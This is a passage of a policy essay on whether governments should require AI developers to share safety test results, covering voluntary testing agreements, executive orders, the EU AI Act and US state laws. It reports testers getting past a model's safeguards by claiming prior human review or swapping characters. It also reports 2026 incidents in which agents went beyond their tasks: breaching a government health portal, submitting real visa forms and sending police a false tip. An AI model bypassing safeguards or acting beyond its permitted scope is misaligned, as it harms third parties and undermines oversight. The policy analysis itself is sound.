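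A duty to report could also let companies send in results as their tests finish and release the model when they like. A 30-day notice would have fitted inside those six weeks with Mythos. It would cause more trouble for a minor update that a company tests in a few days. A shorter notice, or a report on the day of release, would make more sense for such updates, though the government would get less warning.

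### Small firms and large ones

Preparing a report takes lawyers, engineers and secure systems, and much of the cost is the same whether a company is large or small. If reports cost $5 million a year (another invented figure), a company with $50 million in annual revenue would spend a tenth of it on them. Anthropic, with more than $65 billion a year, would spend less than a hundredth of one percent. A safety law could therefore give the large companies it is supposed to control an advantage over smaller ones.

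Legislators usually deal with this by exempting smaller developers. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. DeepSeek's V3 shows how much a compute threshold leaves out. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each weight in use and each token of training data. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

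6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold, yet the model was one of the best open-weight models of its day. The exemption therefore addresses the complaint about small firms but creates a gap in the law. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

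A threshold also doesn't entirely remove the advantage of size. A challenger that has just passed $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on the same $5 million report, more than a hundred times the share Anthropic would spend. That seems very unlikely to decide who succeeds, though, because the chips for a frontier model cost far more.

Industry groups have also fought these laws at the state level. In 2025 the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress lobbied against SB 53, a California bill on frontier models that later became law. A common complaint is that fifty states could demand fifty different reports. That August OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the European code or had a testing agreement with CAISI, the US testing office. The complaint about duplication is reasonable, but it is a better argument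 for a single national reporting requirement than for no requirement.

### Tests written into law

If the law has to specify the tests, as the reply to Polinsky and Shavell suggests, it may specify the wrong ones. If a legislature had written the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking challenges into law in early 2025, it would have chosen a test that every model failed. Within about a year, Mythos Preview could complete most of the challenges, and a harder test would have been needed. Until the law was changed, companies would have had to keep running the old test, using staff who could have been designing a better one.

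Legislators can avoid writing a bad test into law by leaving the choice of tests to an agency. American aviation law partly works this way. When a new aircraft has a feature that existing standards don't cover, the FAA can write special conditions for that design without waiting for Congress. But this takes expert staff, and CAISI's budget is small. It also gives officials the open-ended discretion that Thierer objects to. A more modest law could let each developer choose its tests, as long as it explained them and reported every result. The results would be hard to compare, but the government wouldn't be committed to a bad test.

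### Liability and voluntary testing

Some scholars would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. He also wanted courts to award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes.

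Strict liability would also keep a disclosure requirement from discouraging testing. In the 2006 version of Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, companies under strict liability don't mind revealing what they know, so a legal requirement makes no difference. Customers who expect full compensation have no reason to avoid the riskier product, and the company wants to know about dangers it will have to pay for. Under negligence, where a company pays only if it was careless, a requirement would still discourage testing.

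The weakness of relying on liability is that a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the damage could exceed the value of any AI company, and a court could act only afterwards. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused the harm, and test reports would be useful evidence of what it could do. Liability and reporting may work better together than either does alone.

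Ball and Frazier prefer voluntary testing, with help for anyone whose systems a new model threatens. Under their plan, CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, could unlock extra powers only after finding that a "specific significant incident" was likely to happen imminently. Ball and Frazier think the wide release of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably qualify. A sceptical lawyer might object that a test score shows what a model can do without identifying a specific incident.

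Ball and Frazier also warn that companies will stop cooperating if CISA is careless with what they share. Companies that are required to report may share only what their lawyers say they must, which could be less than they would volunteer to an agency they trust. But Ball and Frazier also tell companies that a voluntary system is most likely to keep a mandatory one "off the table". If companies cooperate for that reason, voluntary testing depends partly on the threat of a legal requirement.

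## What voluntary sharing has delivered

The voluntary system that Ball and Frazier prefer already has a track record. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have let American officials test some of their models before release, and other companies have joined them, although no federal law requires it.

### Testing agreements without a law

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings.

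Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by then, or about two a month since the first agreements. That total doesn't show how many of the models were still unreleased, or how often a test changed what a company released.

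One known benefit of voluntary sharing is better safeguards. CAISI's testers found that they could get past Anthropic's protections by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by swapping some characters for others. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). A voluntary arrangement handles this sort of finding well because the company wants to fix the weakness as much as the government does. It would come under more strain if the testers concluded that a model shouldn't go on sale at all.

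This is a lot of access for a system with no legal force. Congress passed no law requiring such tests in those 20 months, so officials would probably have seen far fewer models before release if they had waited for one. The agreements also survived a serious dispute. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Two months later the Commerce Department still described its testing partnership with Anthropic as "ongoing".

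A company can leave its voluntary agreement whenever it likes. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* notes that a developer that found a dangerous ability in its own model could lawfully decline to submit the model and release it anyway. CAISI can't demand documents or delay a release. Meta, which had launched Muse Spark in April, was not among the five companies with agreements, although SecureWorld wrote in May that every major American frontier developer now took part.

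The government can also weaken the arrangement. The White House pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later. By November CAISI had no permanent head, and two former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Some critics fear that political appointees will now soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money. A law that bound only the companies wouldn't solve this problem, because it wouldn't protect the people who read the results.

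### The June 2026 executive order

The White House's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second route for sharing models, with four steps.

1. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. They also set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models reach it and so count as "covered frontier models".
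2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies and banks can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offers three days complies with the order. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. For Mythos Preview, the government would have had access before Apple, Microsoft and the other early users.

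The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen would fall outside the order, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

Under the order, officials who get access to a model must accept appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and what they may use the model for, and must guard against misuse by their own staff. The order leaves the details to a framework that officials were to design with the developers. The order's final section bars companies from suing the government for breaking it, so a company would have to rely on a separate agreement or an existing law.

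Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises officials to create mandatory licensing, permits or preclearance, meaning government approval before a company releases a model. This clause doesn't mention reporting, so the order neither creates a duty to hand over test results nor rules one out. It also couldn't stop Congress from imposing one.

Officials had 60 days to design the framework and finished on time. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an official said on 3 August that the tests were final but gave no details of what they measured or how the results would be reported. More than a month later the framework was still secret. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the findings or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.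 The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, mentioned it in an interview and called the process "productive".

The benchmark questions should stay secret for the same reasons as the Virology Capabilities Test questions, but those reasons don't apply to a list of participating companies or an outline of the procedure. Without either, outsiders can't tell whether a developer that has said nothing passed the tests, did badly or never took them, which is the problem Dye described in 1985. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to publish the framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith", but outsiders to this process have little else to rely on.

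### Google's late model card

Companies have also promised to share test results with the public, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-known case of a company falling short. In July 2023 Google and other developers promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but published no model card, its equivalent of a system card, until 16 April. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Critics complained that the card contained little about tests for dangerous abilities. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a similar promise made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

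Three weeks is not a long delay, and Google did publish. Its use of the word "experimental" is more worrying. The public could already use the model, but Google decided for itself that an experimental release didn't yet call for a report. The promise had no deadline and no definition of a release that anyone could hold the company to. A law could easily supply both, for instance by requiring a report on the day a developer first offers a model to the public, whatever the developer calls the release.

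### British access to American models

UK AISI depends on voluntary agreements too, and nearly all the models it most wants to test are developed abroad. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release but had not received Anthropic's newest Mythos model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations.

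On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

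The American concern was reasonable, since any government that gets a model like Mythos Preview early could find flaws in American systems before anyone fixes them. Still, a request was apparently enough to interrupt an arrangement between a company and an allied government, and the public learned of it only because officials talked to a reporter.

The interruption seems to have been short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list them all, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. He was confident that access would continue, but The Indian Express quoted him as saying that a country relying on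 someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

An American reporting law would not have helped Britain, since companies would send their results to Washington. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there. The dispute is therefore weak evidence for requiring companies to report to their own governments. It still matters to American readers because UK AISI publishes accounts of its tests and CAISI has stopped, which leaves the British institute as one of the few official sources on what American models can do.

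### What governments learned about the 2026 incidents

The testing agreements are meant to show officials what a model could do, but in 2026 officials also needed to know about actions some models had already taken. Developers were training and testing agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and several of these agents acted on real computer systems unrelated to their tasks. By the start of August, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems.

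In June an OpenAI agent gained access to files on an Australian government portal for Medicare health data. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it on 10 September. Australian officials told the public on 23 September, as CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* noted the next day.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were not compromised. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

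| | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer reported it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Australian health portal (OpenAI)** | June | August | 10 September | 23 September |
| **Visa applications (Anthropic)** | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

The Australian report came between 72 and 101 days after the breach, depending on when in June it happened. OpenAI had known about the breach for between 10 and 40 of those days and could not have reported it earlier. Anthropic took more than four months to discover the first visa application and then a week or two to tell the State Department.

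A legal deadline would shorten the second part of each delay. If companies had to report within three days of learning of an incident, Australia would have heard at least a week earlier. The deadline wouldn't shorten the months before the companies themselves knew, unless the law also required developers to keep records of what their agents do and check them promptly. Without that requirement, the deadline could discourage companies from looking for incidents, as Matthews and Postlewaite feared for product tests.

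The testing agreements also helped little here, because an agreement between a developer and CAISI doesn't get a warning to those affected: an Australian health service, the State Department and a city police force. In the visa case, though, Anthropic contacted the State Department directly.

By September OpenAI had published its own framework for reporting cases in which its models act against its wishes, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). No federal law required it to do this much. But a company that writes its own rules also decides which incidents count, and outsiders can't easily find out about the ones it leaves out.

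### The October directive on incidents

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump has told the government to call AI "super intelligence" or "SI". Five days later, after Anthropic reported the visa applications, the task force's leaders announced that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote in a statement to Curi, Caputo and Fried (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026).

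It is unclear what makes the reporting compulsory. The statement cites no statute, not even the Defense Production Act, on which Biden relied. It refers to a "memorandum of understanding" with the companies and to the government's responsibility for national security. Curi and colleagues observed that it also doesn't explain what would happen to a company that failed to report.

The memorandum is probably the accord that six companies signed at the White House in late September. In the one-page document, they promised internal checks, audits by an outside firm and board reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called it "morally binding". If this is the only basis for the directive, a company that ignored the directive would be breaking a promise, and perhaps not even a clear one, since the commitments CBS News listed don't include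 reporting incidents to the government.

The task force's plans suggest that companies are not yet legally required to report breaches, hacks and attempts to get past safeguards. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that reportedly calls for examining whether they should be, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that at the meeting the task force gave Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, the job of building a reporting system, but discussed no new laws or rules. Two days later, Clayton still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force's 120 days run out in mid-February 2027.

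The administration has other ways to pressure a company. The June order tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. But the main computer crime law punishes people who knowingly or intentionally gain access without permission, and a developer could argue that it never told its agent to do so. Scott Kupor, another of the task force's leaders, has pointed to product liability law, which mostly helps people who have already suffered harm. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that the government can hurt a company commercially without any AI statute. Companies may well obey the directive for that reason, but the next administration could drop it without asking Congress.

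The most precise federal guidance is voluntary. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator has set. A near miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable risk of it. The visa applications appear to fit the definition of a control incident. A model that attacks a simulated network because its testers told it to does not fit. Nor does an agent that obeys a criminal's instructions hidden in a web page, because the agencies count those as instructions too. A hijacked agent can do just as much damage, so a future reporting law would need to cover it separately or leave it to the ordinary rules on cyberattacks.

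### Embedded evaluators and hired auditors

Developers have also offered to let in more outsiders, whom they would choose themselves. On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This could be a real improvement on testing only a finished model. Someone inside the company can see the tests it abandons as well as those it reports, and might notice an incident before the company decides how to classify it.

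The value of the pledge depends on how much the evaluators may see and whom they may tell. OpenAI had introduced some evaluators by 19 November, when the blogger Zvi described them in *AI #195* as "somewhat embedded". No law gives them a right to be at the company.

The six companies that signed the White House accord have also agreed to deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and adopt minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord includes Meta, which was missing from CAISI's five agreements in May, but not Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI.

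None of the milestones that CNA listed involves sending the auditor's findings to the government. Kupor had suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying "We're not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves. Publicly traded companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, but federal law requires those audits and investors can read the auditor's opinion. Under the plans so far, an AI company's auditor would report only to the company that hired it, and officials would have to ask to see a bad result.

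## What the laws in force require companies to hand over

From January 2024 to January 2025, an order from President Biden required developers of the largest AI models to give the Commerce Department the results of their safety tests. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws, but none requires companies to routinely send a government their complete results. Most require only a summary, though the European law also lets officials demand much more.

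### President Biden's order

Order 14110, signed in October 2023, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The text on GovInfo lists what developers had to report:

- what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the training from attack
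- who held the weights, and how they protected them
- how the model had done in red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

NIST was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for four dangers: that a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The order didn't require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help make a biological weapon would have had no result to report.

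The order relied on the Defense Production Act, although lawyers dispute whether the act authorizes such an order. Anyone who wilfully ignores a demand for information under the act risks a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

The Commerce Department issued a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said companies would have to report every time they trained a new large language model and "share with us the results—the safety data" (Stanford Emerging Technology Review). The White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" these reports (Norman-Diamond, 2024). But companies didn't yet have to follow a common standard for the tests (Boak, 2024), so officials may have found the results hard to compare.

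The best official record of what companies reported is a notice in the Federal Register (2024) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that ran the survey. The notice confirms that the bureau collected information this way but doesn't name the companies or describe their answers. It also says the 10^26 threshold was higher than the compute behind "all or virtually all models in use" in September 2024. GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that amount, by outside estimates. Officials may therefore have learned more from the survey about companies' plans and security than about the dangers of finished models.

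The notice proposed replacing the one-off survey with regular reports. Every quarter, a company would have had to email the bureau about any training run above the threshold, including runs it planned for the next six months. The bureau would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to be over the thresholds and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. That is about 330 hours for each of 15 companies, or roughly eight weeks' work for one person.

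This would have given the government unusually early warning of large models, before training began. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the bureau never finished the rule.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can add smaller models. The American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates that only three models exceed the American threshold and about fifteen fall between the two. Developers that give their weights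 away have the same duties if the model poses systemic risk, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The EU AI Act requires developers to prepare technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the model's architecture, number of weights and training method, and the data and compute used. For models with systemic risk, it must also include evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing. European officials can therefore ask for most of what OpenAI withheld about GPT-4. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data.

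For models with systemic risk, the act also requires companies to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack. The wording is broad, so independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must show by other means that it complies, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that such companies may face more requests for information, according to Kodama and Chen.

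Under the code, a company must give the AI Office a "model report" by the time it puts a model on the European market. The report explains how the company tested the model, what it found and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It must include a few randomly chosen prompts and responses from each evaluation, and the AI Office can request more. It must also include any reports from outside evaluators. If the AI Office accepts that a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

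No other Western law now in force requires companies to give a government this much. The random examples are particularly useful because the company can't pick only the flattering ones. But a few examples are much less than a complete set of logs, and hospitals and banks have no time to prepare if the report arrives on the day of release.

The code also requires companies to hire outside evaluators, which the act doesn't. According to CSIS, a company can do without them if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough or if it can't find suitable experts. Industry representatives objected that the requirement went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who helped lead the drafting, answered that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

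The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can require a company to supply information, test a model itself, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In extreme cases, it can also restrict or recall a model. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

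### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply only to developers above both of its thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Each of these developers must produce three kinds of document (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

1. A safety framework, which the developer publishes. It describes how the company tests for catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and how it protects its weights. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
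2. A transparency report, which the developer publishes no later than the day it releases a new model. It summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.
3. A confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from the company's own use of its models. This goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.

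When a company releases a model, California receives no more information about its tests than the public does. A system card satisfies the requirement for a transparency report, so the law requires most leading developers to do what they already did. However, a developer must now publish its report by the time it makes a model available for others to use, even if it calls the release experimental, so Google could no longer use the excuse it gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card.

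The confidential summaries give the state information the public doesn't have, but they may come too late to serve as a warning. If a developer sent its quarterly summary just before using a new model internally for only six weeks, as long as Mythos Preview was used internally, the next summary wouldn't be due until well after the developer had announced the model.

A developer can black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The act has no routine procedure for officials to inspect that version, though the attorney general could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit.

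Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A break-in by an AI agent to another organisation's systems probably doesn't count unless the harm is catastrophic, or unless the model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. On that reading, Anthropic wouldn't have had to tell California that its model had filed visa applications with the State Department. The European code, by contrast, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights.

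Legislators removed some stronger provisions before the bill passed. An earlier version would have made companies publish their assessments of risk from internal use, according to a committee analysis posted by California Compute (2025). In July 2025 legislators added a requirement to hire outside evaluators but later removed it, so a company now has to disclose only the extent to which it used them. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions that decide whom the law covers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the final version, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change them.

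SB 53 does give the state another way to learn of results that a company omits. It bars developers from punishing employees who work on these risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority that the company is creating a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or breaking the law. For example, an employee who knew that the company had left a serious test failure out of its report could come forward. This depends on an employee taking the risk, but that employee would know which results to look for.

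Because companies keep their model designs secret, it is difficult for outsiders to check which companies the law covers. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS concluded that only xAI and OpenAI would meet both the revenue and compute thresholds. Kodama and Chen also list Google and Anthropic among the companies that the Californian and European rules govern. SB 53 partly accounts for this problem by requiring the Department of Technology, when it recommends new definitions, to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

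### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, but it requires more detailed safety frameworks and gives companies only 72 hours to report most incidents, or 24 if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. An early version required outside evaluations and protected whistleblowers, but both provisions were removed before the governor signed it, according to CSIS.

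Illinois approved a similar law, SB 315, in 2026, and kept the compulsory independent evaluations that California and New York had dropped. This may be the most important difference between the state laws, because an evaluator with enough access can check a company's summary against the original results, which an official who receives only the summary can't do. According to CSIS, SB 315 and California's law set the same deadlines for incident reports, usually 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent.

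### China's security assessments

In China, rules that took effect in August 2023 require any company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion to assess the service's security and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. In practice, the company can't launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing. A 2024 technical standard called for at least 2,000 test questions and for the model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it shouldn't answer. The tests are mostly about what a chatbot may say, and much of the forbidden content is political. The standard barely covers whether a model could help with a biological weapon or hack a network. The rules also don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

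### How the Western laws compare

Illinois's law is close to California's apart from its independent evaluations, so the table shows the other four regimes.

| | Main developers covered | Test results | Incident reports | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Order 14110 (2023–2025)** | Models above 10^26 operations | Red-team results, to the Commerce Department | No separate duty | $10,000 and a year in prison |
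| **EU AI Act and code** | Models above 10^25 operations, and others the AI Office adds | Model report by release; documentation and access to the model on request | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| **California SB 53** | Models above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Public summary by release; confidential summary of internal risks every three months | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
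| **New York RAISE Act (from 2027)** | As in California | Much as in California | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The penalties differ greatly in size. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's level in 2026, earns $1 million in about eight minutes. Three percent of its revenue would be almost $2 billion. California could fine a company for several violations at once, and a lawsuit would also be embarrassing. Even so, a company that would lose a great deal by publishing a bad result has little financial reason to fear a California fine.

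### What the laws have produced so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed summary of their training data, and asked how they complied with copyright law. So this first large round of requests was at least as much about how companies build their models as about how dangerous the models are.

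It isn't clear how much pressure the requests put on companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the related rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Mondaq doesn't specify whether this rule applies to requests about general-purpose models. If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then test the model itself.

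The Commission also requested information about the agents that had broken into outside systems. In September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control and reminded them that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October it became public that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received requests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. By then the Commission was reviewing companies' replies. The requests don't establish that any company broke the law.

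The incidents exposed a possible gap in the act. Several of the agents were still in testing, and some lawyers argue that the act covers only models on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official replied to this argument. The official said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the European market, and gave the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example. A court might not accept this reading. If it did, the AI Office could demand information about an unreleased model after an accident but perhaps not before one, when a test result would be most useful.

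The act may also not cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally or sells only in America, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Such a model isn't on the European market, so the company would probably not have to give the AI Office a model report, even if the model could attack European networks.

The best-known accusation of a breach in California so far came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. Fortune reported the group's claim that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cyberattacks, which the group said triggered a requirement for protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging work. OpenAI answered that its framework required those protections only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, but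 conceded that the wording was ambiguous. No fine appears to have followed.

The dispute shows a weakness in making companies' own promises binding. SB 53 punishes a developer that breaks its framework, but the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company with vague commitments is less likely to break them. Still, the attorney general can now take OpenAI to court, whereas before SB 53 the Midas Project could only have accused the company of breaking a promise.

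The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, examines how California should implement SB 53. Ziosi and her co-authors consider the law a critical first step and want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The second recommendation is timely because in 2026 agents broke into several organisations' systems in ways that California's definition of an incident probably doesn't cover. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI. The ties to Anthropic and OpenAI are relevant to the report's praise for a law that lets companies design their own safety practices.

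The public doesn't yet know how many incidents companies have reported to California. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblowers. If the office's first report shows few or no incidents, that could mean that little went wrong, that companies failed to report incidents, or that the law didn't require them to report. The hacking incidents of 2026 make the last explanation a serious possibility.

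## Whether governments can receive results without exposing secrets

Opponents of reporting laws warn that any information a government holds can leak to a rival, a criminal or a hostile state. The risk depends on how much it needs to hold, and officials could answer many safety questions with less information than the European law lets them request.

### How much a reviewer has to know

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, a tester sends the model requests and reads its answers. White-box access also lets the tester see and change the model's weights, activations and gradients. Gradients measure how much an answer would change if one of the model's numbers changed slightly. Grey-box access lies between the two. "Outside-the-box" access gives the tester information about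 how the company made and tested the model, such as its code, training data and internal results.

The table applies these distinctions to four questions that a government might ask.

| | Company's test results | Access to the model | Design details |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the model help with a cyberattack?** | Useful, especially with logs | Black-box, with safeguards off | Not needed |
| **Do its safeguards hold?** | Useful | Black-box, in the version customers will use | Those of the filters help |
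| **Did its training hide bad behaviour?** | Weak evidence | Probably white-box | Training data and methods probably needed |
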